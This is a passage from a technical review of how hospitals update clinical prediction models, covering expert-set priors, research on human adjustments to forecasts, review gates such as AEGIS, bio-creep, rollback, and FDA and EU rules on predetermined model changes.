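4. Adding −0.19 to the log-odds of 10% gives a risk of 8.4%.

The combined estimate is still uncertain, with a 95% range from about 6.8% to 10.3%.

Most clinicians would find it hard to state a standard deviation in log-odds, so it is easier to ask them for a range that they are 95% sure contains the new mortality rate. A standard deviation of 0.15 corresponds to a range from 6.1% to 10.4%. It also gives the clinicians' opinion the same weight as data from about 540 patients, and it is useful to show them this number before they commit to the range.

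Feng and colleagues set the prior in their online Bayesian method without asking experts. In the COPD study, they centred it on an estimate from 1,000 admissions and chose its width to limit the harm that updating could do compared with leaving the model alone. Centring the prior on an expected change allows a faster response but reduces that protection.

### When the experts are confident and wrong

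Suppose the experts have the same expectation but give it a standard deviation of 0.05. They are then 95% sure that mortality will be between 7.3% and 8.8%, and their opinion carries as much weight as data from about 4,900 patients. The table shows the predicted mortality after 400 and 4,000 patients, if deaths occur at exactly the true rate.

| True mortality | Cautious prior (0.15), 400 patients | Cautious prior, 4,000 patients | Confident prior (0.05), 400 patients | Confident prior, 4,000 patients |
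|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (experts right) | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 10% (no effect) | 8.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| 12% (treatment harmful) | 9.8% | 11.6% | 8.3% | 9.9% |

At 400 admissions a month, it takes ten months to reach 4,000 patients. If the treatment is harmful, the confident prior still gives a predicted risk of 9.9% then, below the old 10%, even though mortality has been 12% throughout. An update based on the data alone would have shown the rise.

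After 400 patients, a cautious prior makes the estimate more accurate on average than the data alone if the true mortality is between about 6% and 10%, so it does no worse even if the treatment has no effect. This range is wide because 400 patients give a very imprecise measure of mortality. The confident prior helps only between about 6.6% and 9.4%, and it can do lasting damage if the experts are wrong, while gaining little if they are right.

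Software can check for a conflict before it combines the two estimates. If 48 of the first 400 patients die, the data and the confident prior are 2.8 standard errors apart. This would be rare if the experts were right, so the software should set the prior aside and alert someone to investigate. If 40 die, the gap is only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The check would not yet reveal that the treatment had done nothing, but after 4,000 patients at the same death rate, the gap would be 3.4 standard errors.

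### Clinical against statistical prediction

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' intuitive predictions with those of simple statistical rules and found that the rules typically did better. Later research in different settings has confirmed this, according to *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology*. The best-known summary of this research is Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

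Statistical methods have a small average advantage over human judgement. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a review covering psychology, medicine, forensics and finance in which the advantage was 0.12 standard deviations. A formula also costs far less than an expert's time.

Meehl allowed for an exception, now called the broken leg. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore the formula. The fact is easy to verify, it almost settles the outcome, and the formula doesn't include it. Clinicians can easily persuade themselves that they have found a broken leg when the circumstance has little effect or is already in the formula.

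In Meehl's comparisons, clinicians and formulas had the same information. The comparisons therefore test how well people combine facts, and are much weaker evidence about an expert who knows a fact that the formula lacks. For example, an expert may know about a new laboratory test or a change in anaesthetic gases, which could make the formula's predictions wrong for every patient in the hospital at once.

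### What happened when companies adjusted their forecasts

Many companies have staff adjust software forecasts of each product's sales, which has produced thousands of expert corrections with known outcomes. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved average accuracy in three of them. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

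Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points in the three companies that were not retailers. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin blame on optimism about promotions and price cuts. If those companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments did better than small ones because staff risk embarrassment by making large adjustments, so they make them only with good reason. Forecasters seemed to make some of the small ones mainly to show that they were doing their job.

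At the retailer, upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. The forecasters often estimated how much stock would almost certainly be enough, rather than how much the shops would probably sell. Telling people to estimate only probable sales may not work. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments in which stock targets influenced forecasts even though participants were told to predict the most likely demand. In their own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, high stock targets led to more overestimation during promotions.

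Forecasters also adjust software forecasts when they have no additional information. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, review experiments in which people saw patterns in random variation and changed good forecasts because of them. In one experiment, people kept making adjustments even while a display showed that these were costing them money. Adjustments for a known event that the software had not included, such as a promotion, were likely to help if the information was reliable and the effect was large enough to distinguish from the noise.

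*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), the largest recent test, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. The paper found only weak evidence that forecasters effectively used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for systematic bias improved them.

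### Expert elicitation in medicine

There is less evidence from medicine. *Prediction of persistent shoulder pain in general practice* compared a statistical model with two models designed by a panel of experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they largely agree. Both expert models performed worse than the statistical model. But the researchers had to test them on an existing dataset that did not contain exactly the variables the panel had asked for, and they warn against concluding that statistical scores are superior to clinical prognosis.

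*Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* reports that clinicians' intuitive estimates of how long palliative cancer patients will live are mostly inaccurate and tend to be too long. A prior for a new treatment could be similarly optimistic, especially if it comes from the people who introduced the treatment.

Clinicians' forecasts are harder to check than sales forecasts. In *Surgeon Preferences and Outcome Predictions for Displaced Distal Radius Fractures* (2026), 151 surgeons made 4,832 predictions about how elderly patients with broken wrists would fare under alternative treatments. The researchers could score only 2,416, because nobody can know how a patient would have done on the treatment they didn't get. But a forecast of mortality after a hospital adopts a new treatment can be compared with the mortality that follows. No study seems to have tested how well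 clinicians forecast the size of a change in a model's calibration.

### Updating a model and overriding one prediction

Research on clinical prediction mostly counts against doctors who override a model's risk estimate for an individual patient by weighing up facts the model already has. That objection doesn't apply to an anaesthetist who says the model should include outpatient surgery, because the software still does the weighing. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that several researchers have proposed this division of labour, in which people identify the predictors and models combine them. The nausea model is a successful example.

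Setting a prior or a temporary adjustment is more like a business forecaster's correction, because the expert also supplies the number. The finding about small adjustments probably carries over. If an expert lowers the average prediction from 10% to 9.5%, a hospital would need about 28,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. At 400 admissions a month, that would take nearly six years, so the hospital could rarely learn whether the adjustment had helped.

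The finding about direction should not carry over literally to hospitals, because higher mortality, unlike higher sales, is bad news. If optimism caused the companies' errors, hospitals should be most suspicious of expected falls in mortality. A doctor may also make the retailer's mistake, deliberately overstating the risk of sepsis for fear of missing a case. The hospital should ask for the most likely rate, and allow for the harm of missed cases when it sets the alert threshold.

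Experts' reasons for discarding old data also need checking. Forecasters at one of the companies never used sales data more than three years old because "the trends were different" then, and Fildes and Goodwin found no evidence that they had tested this. Some companies' software used only the last six months of data. A hospital that discarded its older data after every reported change in practice would soon be fitting its models to very few deaths.

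A wrong prior can do much more harm than a wrong override, because an override affects one patient, while an update at a hospital with 400 admissions a month affects 4,800 patients a year. But the update also gives the hospital enough outcomes to find the mistake and learn from it. If past treatments at a hospital had achieved, on average, half the effect that its experts had expected, the prior in the worked example would be about −0.12 instead of −0.245, and the combined estimate of mortality would be 9.0% instead of 8.4%.

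This kind of correction requires a record of what the experts expected and why. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Companies can measure their forecasters' bias from thousands of adjustments, but a hospital may introduce only a few important treatments a year. Several hospitals would probably have to pool their records to learn how far to trust their experts' numbers.

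## Designing review gates for model updates

Software can produce a candidate model every month, or even after every ten patients, and any candidate may be based on too few deaths or reflect a new billing code or the effects of treatment. A review gate can stop a bad candidate but also delays good ones.

### Four designs compared

| Design | What speeds it up | What delays it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
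| A person approves every update | Few updates, and one named person who can decide | Committee dates, absences, requests for more data | Reviewers approve everything out of habit, or block good updates |
| Rules approve routine updates and refer the rest | Software decides routine cases at once | Only the referred updates wait | A harmful update passes because it fits the recorded data |
| Updates go live at once and people review them later | Nobody has to act first | Nothing delays the update, but the review may come late | Patients get bad predictions until the review |
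| Clinicians can only stop or reverse a model | Stopping needs no analysis | Someone has to notice the harm | Hidden errors continue, and stopping may leave no usable model |

Approving every update by hand suits a model that changes once or twice a year. If a committee meets monthly, a candidate update waits about 15 days on average for the next meeting. The self-updating COPD model in San Francisco changed every 10 admissions, so it would have needed about 10,000 approvals over eight years. Lee (2026) notes that the frequency and scope of changes affect whether oversight is feasible. Even with few updates, a reviewer who has seen 19 good candidates in a row will probably not examine the twentieth closely.

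Rules let reviewers spend their time on unusual updates, but they usually test a candidate on the same kind of records it learned from. A candidate that had learned from the new sepsis payment codes, for example, would pass a calibration test on the new records even though the patients were no sicker.

The choice between reviewing first and deploying first depends on how often updates are harmful and how harmful they are. Suppose a hospital has 400 admissions a month, one update in ten is harmful, and a review takes a month and always catches a harmful update. Over ten updates, reviewing first leaves 9 × 400 = 3,600 patients with errors that the good updates would have corrected. Deploying first exposes 400 patients to the harmful one. Reviewing first is better only if the harmful update does more than nine times as much harm per patient as those errors. An update that withdraws treatment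 from many patients could easily do that much harm, but one that moves the average prediction from 10% to 11% probably couldn't.

Many hospitals can stop using a model but can't retune it. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond One-Time Validation* that only the manufacturer of a commercial device has the technical access to retune it. They want clinicians to report safety incidents and changes in procedure to the manufacturer, which would then test and retune the device. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with a device maker. Stopping the model worked at Michigan, where nurses could see that there were too many sepsis alerts. It would not have helped with the lead-screening reminder in Boston, because the reminder failed for 850 days without anyone noticing.

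No published study seems to have compared the four designs on the same drifting model.

### How AEGIS sorts updates

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed rules, developed at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, for the second design. The preprint dates from March 2026, and the Greek news site Newsbeast reports that *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 13 October. Newsbeast lists the same four decisions and separate alarm as the preprint, and adds that AEGIS is a decision-support tool with no authority to approve anything.

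AEGIS has three modules:

1. The data module manages three sets of patients. The training set grows with every batch. The "Golden" set is a fixed test set that the model never learns from. The "Drifting" set is the newest batch, which first tests the model and then joins the training set.
2. The monitoring module measures performance on the Golden set and the newest batch. For the sepsis model, it also calculates a drift score, the share of 34 monitored inputs whose distribution has changed significantly.
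3. The decision module checks the candidate against a list of conditions, starting with the most serious, and stops at the first one that applies. Separately, it checks whether the model already in use is still safe.

The preprint sets these conditions for sepsis, where sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags:

| Output | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65 |
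| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model |
| Conditional approval (deploy with closer monitoring) | The drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above applies |
| Alarm about the model in use | Its sensitivity on the newest batch is below 0.65 or clearly worse than on the Golden set, or the drift score is above 0.90 |

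The alarm is separate because an unsafe current model and an unsafe candidate need different responses. If both are unsafe, the hospital can't keep using the current model or replace it with the candidate. Afdideh and colleagues regard this as the most serious state.

Users can also switch off categories. In a second test, with a model that outlined brain tumours on scans, the researchers used only approval, rejection and the alarm. They reasoned that a model for planning surgery either meets the standard or doesn't.

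### The sepsis test

The sepsis test used public records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of them in the Golden set. The researchers trained a model and then retrained it ten times. They designed the last five batches to trigger particular decisions.

| Iteration | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Ordinary patients | 0.723 to 0.753 | 0.926 to 0.933 | 0 | Approve (six times) |
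| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary patients | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with wildly distorted measurements | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 ordinary patients | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with false labels and noisy measurements | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

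The software therefore gave eight approvals, one conditional approval, one clinical review and one rejection.

Afdideh and colleagues report that their study involved no human participants and that they did not measure the burden of human oversight. The software labelled iteration 7 "clinical review", but no clinician reviewed it before the simulation moved on to iteration 8. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether reviewers would have made a good decision, how long they would have taken, or whether they would have found the cause of the fall in sensitivity at iteration 7. Afdideh and colleagues attribute that fall to the second hospital's patients, who had joined the training set one batch earlier. A reviewer who knew where that batch came from might have worked this out quickly.

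### What the rules let through

The software did not apply its own rules consistently. The first approved model had a sensitivity of 0.723. Iteration 7's sensitivity was 0.021 lower, which exceeded the tolerance of 0.015, so it went to clinical review. Iteration 8's was 0.026 lower and should also have gone to review, but the software approved it.

The two iterations differed by very few patients. If sepsis was as common in the Golden set as in the first training set (8.8%), the Golden set contained about 360 sepsis cases. The shortfall at iteration 7 would then be seven or eight missed cases, and iteration 8 would have missed about two more. According to the preprint, 4,067 patients are enough to compare single figures without margins of error, but sensitivity depends only on the patients with sepsis.

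Ward staff might also have objected to iteration 9. Its specificity of 0.856 means that it flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, more than twice the first model's 6.7%. Nurses would probably have noticed the extra false alarms within days, but the software approved the model because specificity only had to stay above 0.60.

The drift rules also have a gap, because a score of 0.5 leads to conditional approval but a score of 0.8 triggers neither conditional approval nor an alarm. At iteration 8, the score of 1.000 triggered the alarm but did not affect the decision on the new model. Afdideh and colleagues argue that such an alarm strengthens the case for deploying the new model, but the model had passed its tests on ordinary patients, and those results don't show that it would perform any better on the distorted measurements.

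None of the sepsis conditions tests calibration, so a hospital that wanted to use AEGIS for recalibration would have to add one.

Rules can't settle which scans a model update should be tested on, so someone who knows which patients are coming has to choose the test set. In the brain tumour test, the Golden set contained scans taken after treatment, but from iteration 7 the model also learned from scans taken before surgery. Between iterations 7 and 12, the model's score on the Golden set fell from 0.742 to 0.698, where 1 means perfect overlap with an expert's outline. Its score on the new batches rose from 0.892 to 0.931 by iteration 11, although some batches may have been easier than others. The software rejected every candidate after iteration 7, which was right if the hospital would mainly scan treated patients but possibly wrong if it would mainly scan patients before surgery.

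### How acceptable updates can add up to a worse model

Updates that each look acceptable can pass a review gate one by one and together make the model worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. In their simulations, a new model is acceptable if it improves either sensitivity or specificity and lowers neither by more than five percentage points.

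Suppose the current model has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%:

1. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%. It is acceptable.
2. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%. Compared with the first update, it is also acceptable.
3. Both measures are now 1.25 points lower than at the start. After ten such updates, both are 73.75%.

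Feng and colleagues simulated updates of this kind. A policy that compared each candidate only with the last approved model accepted about nine updates on average, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. A stricter policy that compared each candidate with every model approved so far accepted about one update, and sensitivity ended at 0.778. In the worked example, the stricter policy would have stopped the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures.

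Comparing candidates only with the original model isn't enough either. In another simulation, the models first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Because the original's sensitivity was only 0.697, a policy that used it as the only standard kept approving models that were worse than their predecessors. Sensitivity ended at 0.749, compared with 0.799 under the strict policy. The AEGIS sepsis rules have the same weakness. After iteration 9 reached a sensitivity of 0.824, a candidate with 0.71 could still have passed, because the rules compared it with the first model's 0.723.

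The strict policy also limits mistakes due to chance by setting an error budget, for example 0.2 expected bad approvals in any 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test falls outside the 15-round window. Spread evenly, the budget allows each test an error rate of about 1.3%, much stricter than the usual 5%.

A strict approval policy slows down good updates. When the simulated developer retrained a model on a growing dataset, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 0.922 over the whole run, compared with 0.825 under the strict policy. The final models were almost equally good.

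The guarantee assumes stable conditions, which is a more serious limitation for a hospital dealing with drift. Feng and colleagues also simulated changing conditions, in which models that were worse on average sometimes looked better at the time of the test. The strict policy approved some of them, and sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 when the model was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) acknowledges that the earlier method controls errors only when the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues suggest having software approve updates from day to day and experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years.

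### How much work reviewers would have

Suppose a hospital checks 50 models every month in four subgroups. That is 50 × 12 × 4 = 2,400 checks a year, and a 5% false-alarm rate produces 120 false alarms. If 25 real changes also occur each year and the checks catch 80% of them, reviewers will see 140 alarms, of which 20, or one in seven, are real. That proportion is not much better than the Epic Sepsis Model's at Michigan, and reviewers might come to ignore the alarms as clinicians ignore alerts.

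The hospital could require two alarms in a row. If each month's patients are new, this would cut false alarms to about six a year. But if a real change has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm each month, the average time to detect it would rise from two months to six. The hospital could instead lower the false-alarm rate to 1%, which would mean 24 false alarms a year. Detecting a rise in mortality from 10% to 13% would then take about 1,240 patients instead of 840, or four more months for a subgroup with 100 admissions a month.

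Careful human review takes a lot of time. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how a software company tested versions of a program that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing scoring criteria for 823 cases, at a median of 18 minutes per case. Reading charts to investigate drift is a different task, but at 18 minutes per chart, reading 20 charts for each of 120 false alarms a year would take 720 hours.

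The clinicians wrote the criteria once, and the company then used software to apply them to seven versions at a computing cost of about $3,600 per version. A hospital could also ask clinicians to define important subgroups and unacceptable errors once, then have software check every candidate against them.

An analyst can also screen the alarms. At half an hour for each of the 140 alarms, screening would take the analyst 70 hours. If the analyst passes on a quarter of them, and two reviewers each spend an hour on every alarm passed on, the reviewers would spend a combined 70 hours. These times are guesses, and a hospital should measure its own before it adds more models.

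### A workable gate

The gate proposed below combines rules with human review. It draws on the failures described above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Software first tests the candidate model on recent patients whose data were not used to fit it. It compares the candidate with the current model, the original, and the best earlier version, all on the same patients. If a small intercept update passes, it goes live without review unless staff have reported a change in coding or treatment. Reviewers examine refits, new predictors, updates that move many patients across a treatment threshold, and anything that fails a test. They also check a random tenth of the automatic approvals to find problems the rules miss.

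For each referred update, the reviewers get one page with:

- the reason for the referral, what changed in the model, and how many events it learned from
- calibration and ranking for all patients and the main subgroups, with margins of error
- how often the rules would reach the same decision on random resamples of the test patients, a measure that AEGIS defines
- how many of last month's patients would have moved above or below the treatment threshold
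- known changes in coding, tests, treatments and patient mix
- how many of the flagged patients received treatment, and whether that share has risen

In the earlier example of treatment feedback, the candidate update lowers a correct prediction of 40% to 20% and passes every calibration test. But the page shows that doctors had treated all 1,000 patients, and that the update would put all of them below the 30% treatment threshold. A clinician should see from these two facts that the update would withdraw a treatment that works.

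Reviewers should leave the statistics to the tests and spend their time on why the change happened and whether it will last.

A clinician from the service that uses the model and an analyst who did not build the candidate update decide whether to approve it. Each has a deputy, and the chair of the hospital's AI committee settles disagreements. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons without improving them, which is a good reason not to let an update's developers be its only reviewers.

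A reasonable time limit for the review is two working days if there is an alarm about the current model and two weeks if there isn't. At 400 admissions a month, about 190 more patients get predictions from the current model during a two-week wait. Reviewers may ask for more data once, with a new deadline.

The default when nobody answers should depend on the state of both models:

| Candidate | No alarm about the current model | Alarm about the current model |
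|---|---|---|
| Passed every test, but needs review | Keep the current model | If only the intercept changed and few patients cross a threshold, deploy for 30 days; otherwise keep the current model with a warning |
| Failed a test that requires review | Keep the current model | Keep the current model with a warning to users, and call the committee chair |
| Rejected | Keep the current model | Call the chair the same day, and switch the model off if staff can work safely without it |

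The 30-day deployment should not apply if the share of flagged patients receiving treatment has risen, because treatment feedback may have caused the alarm.

### Silent trials

A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the candidate's predictions, needs only a week to find missing inputs, wrong units and an unexpected number of alerts. Checking calibration takes longer, because in a month with about 40 expected deaths, even a perfectly calibrated candidate could have a ratio of observed to expected deaths from about 0.7 to 1.3, and the last outcomes arrive 30 days after the month ends. A one-week trial makes sense for most updates, while a refit or a new predictor may justify two months or more.

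A silent trial can't detect the harm in the treatment example. Doctors still see the current model's prediction of 40% during the trial and treat everyone, so the candidate model's prediction of 20% looks correct until that model goes live.

The hospital could instead deploy the candidate on one ward and compare that ward with a similar one. With 100 patients on each, it would see about 40 complications on the ward using the candidate and 20 on the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the trial would cause about 20 avoidable complications, so reviewers should ask about treatment before running such a trial.

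### Rolling an update back

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the model. This is easiest with distinct, numbered versions, which Hellmeier and colleagues prefer to continuous learning, partly for documentation. If a model changes after every patient, software has to save copies at intervals so that there is an earlier version to restore. The hospital should also store the version number with every prediction, because staff can't tell which version failed if the monitoring data mixes two of them.

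One senior clinician or analyst on duty should be able to order a rollback without waiting for a committee. The hospital can also set automatic triggers for a rollback, such as a doubling of the daily number of alerts. Staff need to practise restoring the old version before an emergency, and the hospital needs to message clinicians about any rollback because patients' predicted risks will change again.

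An old version isn't always safe to restore. If the laboratory has changed its units since that version was in use, the old model will process the results incorrectly. Restoring it also brings back the miscalibration that prompted the update. Keeping the old version running in the background helps with both problems, because staff can see how it would perform today. Afdideh and colleagues also propose monitoring disagreement between the old and new models, since a sudden rise could reveal corrupted data, but they have not tested this.

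Restoring the model leaves the bad data in the training set. In the AEGIS sepsis test, every batch was added to that set, whatever the software's decision on the model. After the rejection at iteration 10, the 25,000 corrupted records were just over half of the 48,994 in the set, and the next candidate would have learned from them again. Whoever rejects or reverses an update therefore also has to decide which records the software may still use.

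## What regulators require and what hospitals do

A hospital can design its own review gate for a model it built, but a company that sells a model as a medical device must also satisfy a regulator. In the United States, the manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, so a model that recalibrates every month might need twelve submissions a year.

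Congress created an exception to this in December 2022. A manufacturer can now describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no further submission.

The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and follows a December 2024 version with the same title (FDA, 2024). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), summarises the August version. The summary has the same three-part plan and six example scenarios as the 2024 text, so the 2024 text is a good guide to the details.

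The guidance is only advice, but manufacturers must follow an authorised plan. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which are legal terms for products that manufacturers may not sell. The FDA can then go to court or have the products seized.

### The three parts of a plan

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at some sites. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
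2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests a candidate model must pass, and how the update will reach users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

None of the FDA's six scenarios is about simple recalibration, but a plan for a sepsis model might let software adjust the intercept at each hospital once a quarter, keeping it within 0.5 of its authorised value. Each update would need data from at least 200 sepsis cases, and the updated model would need a ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) between 0.8 and 1.25 in patients whose data were not used for the update. If the updated model failed this test, the hospital would keep the current version. The impact assessment would estimate how many extra false alarms or missed cases the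 largest permitted change could cause.

A limit of 0.5 would not have prevented the harm in the earlier example of treatment feedback, even though it allows a prediction of 10% to move only to between 6.3% and 15.5%. The correct prediction of 40% would still have fallen below the 30% treatment threshold, to 28.8% instead of 20%. A plan for this kind of model should also limit how many patients an update can move across a treatment threshold.

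### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA will consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, even continuously, but it doesn't promise to authorise them. It notes that automatic updates add complexity, suggests setting boundaries on what they can change, and recommends discussing them with the agency before submission. Its decision will depend on the benefits and risks of the device, the proposed changes, and its own experience with such plans.

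A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals. In an FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition, for whom it previously had too little data, and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies. The manufacturer needs no new submission if it follows the plan.

The plan should state which local factors justify any site-specific changes. This comes close to asking for the cause of miscalibration, as Swaminathan and colleagues would want. But the guidance doesn't specify how detailed the answer must be, and a manufacturer might simply name the symptom, poor calibration at the site.

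All changes must keep the device within its intended use. In another FDA example, a company retrains a monitor that detects when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the company can release a version with fewer false alarms if sensitivity stays within an agreed margin. If the retrained model can also predict instability in advance, the company can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

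### What the guidance says about human involvement

The FDA's 2024 guidance does not require a clinician at the hospital to approve an update. An update counts as manual if it involves "human input, action, review, and/or decision-making", but the person could be an engineer at the manufacturer. The guidance mentions clinicians mostly in connection with testing. For example, if their judgement determines the correct answers in the test data, the FDA asks how many took part, what their qualifications were, and how the manufacturer resolved their disagreements.

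The FDA doesn't count a manufacturer's decision to skip a planned change as a deviation from its predetermined change control plan. A company could therefore let a clinical panel veto any candidate model. But the panel could replace the calculated correction with an expert's estimate, or add a temporary adjustment for an expected wave of infection, only if the plan already included that method.

The rules are equally strict about outcomes. In a second version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in its plan, even though it had planned the modification itself. Suppose a sepsis model learns from billing codes and the coding rules change. Switching to laboratory cultures and antibiotic orders might be the best response, but the plan wouldn't cover it. The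 company could stop updating the model while it applied for permission.

If a candidate fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the candidate. The manufacturer can test again if a root cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Nobody has to look for a cause when a candidate passes, even though the candidates in earlier examples that had learned from treatment feedback or new billing codes would have passed.

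Updates that are each acceptable can add up to a worse model. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that each new version be compared with both the original device and the last modified version. But a model that has improved since the original could gradually lose its gains and still pass both comparisons. Suppose sensitivity rises from 70% to 82%, and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points in either comparison. Eight further updates could each lose 1.5 points and pass, returning sensitivity to 70%. The appendix could close this gap with its question about how the manufacturer will test for equal or better performance than "previously validated versions", including the original.

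The appendix has dozens of such questions, about topics such as missing data, overfitting and high-risk subgroups. One is whether errors in the reference standard might be correlated with the device's errors, as they would be if a sepsis alert led a doctor to order the tests that define sepsis. But none directly addresses how the manufacturer will distinguish drift from the effect of treatment prompted by the device's predictions. This is a serious omission for a model that retrains on patients whose treatment it has influenced.

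### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk AI system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change to a system that continues to learn while in use isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the reasons for the rule, adds that the assessment must have covered the change.

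The exception in Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act seems narrower than the American one for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The Act's recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas a PCCP can also cover updates that people make. It is unclear whether a model that engineers refit once a year "continues to learn" in the European sense. Article 43(4) doesn't mention site-specific updates or require anyone to approve individual changes, though the Act has separate human oversight requirements.

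Medical device manufacturers have until 2 August 2028 to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. A table by the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL gives the 2028 date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in fields such as credit scoring and recruitment.

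The rules could change again before then. According to an analysis on Mondaq written before the Omnibus became law, machinery had received a full exemption from direct application of the AI Act but medical devices had not, so their makers would probably have to follow both the Act and the medical device rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make the medical device rules the main framework. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online copy still shows the earlier wording, so manufacturers should check the amended text before relying on the exception.

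### Models outside these rules

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) exists only as part of a device's marketing authorisation, so a model that was never submitted to the FDA, such as a readmission score that a hospital developed for its own wards, does not have one. The hospital has to decide for itself which updates to allow and who should review them.

A model written by a hospital's own staff may still count as a medical device under US law. The law defines a device by its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease, regardless of who made it. But it excludes certain software functions, so the hospital needs legal advice on each model.

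For an authorised device, a predetermined change control plan covers only changes that would otherwise require a new submission. The manufacturer can make smaller changes if it documents them in its quality system. Whether recalibration counts as small depends on its effect. Moving the average prediction from 10% to 10.2% might matter little on a ward that uses the model to sort a worklist, but a change that withdraws treatment from hundreds of patients clearly affects safety.

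### What a hospital should settle with a vendor

The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor the safety and performance of their devices as those devices change. But a manufacturer may not know when a hospital has bought a new laboratory analyser or merged with a rural clinic, and the hospital, which does know, usually can't alter the model. The FDA's guidance is written for manufacturers and doesn't ask hospitals to pass this information on, so the contract should name someone at the hospital to send it and someone at the manufacturer to receive it.

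A hospital negotiating a contract can also use several of the questions in the FDA's appendix. The last column of the table lists suggested terms to agree on.

| Subject | What the FDA asks the manufacturer | What the hospital should agree with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | How will users learn about updates? | How many days in advance, and who receives the notice |
| Refusal | Can users opt out of an update? | How long the vendor will support the old version |
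| Rollback | Is there a plan for restoring an earlier version? | Who can order it at night or on a weekend |
| Version | How will users see which version produced a result? | A version number stored with every prediction |
| Monitoring | Will users receive information on real-world performance? | Calibration results for this hospital as well as for all sites combined |
| Earlier patients | Will the new version reassess existing patients? | Who tells the ward if a patient's risk changes substantially |

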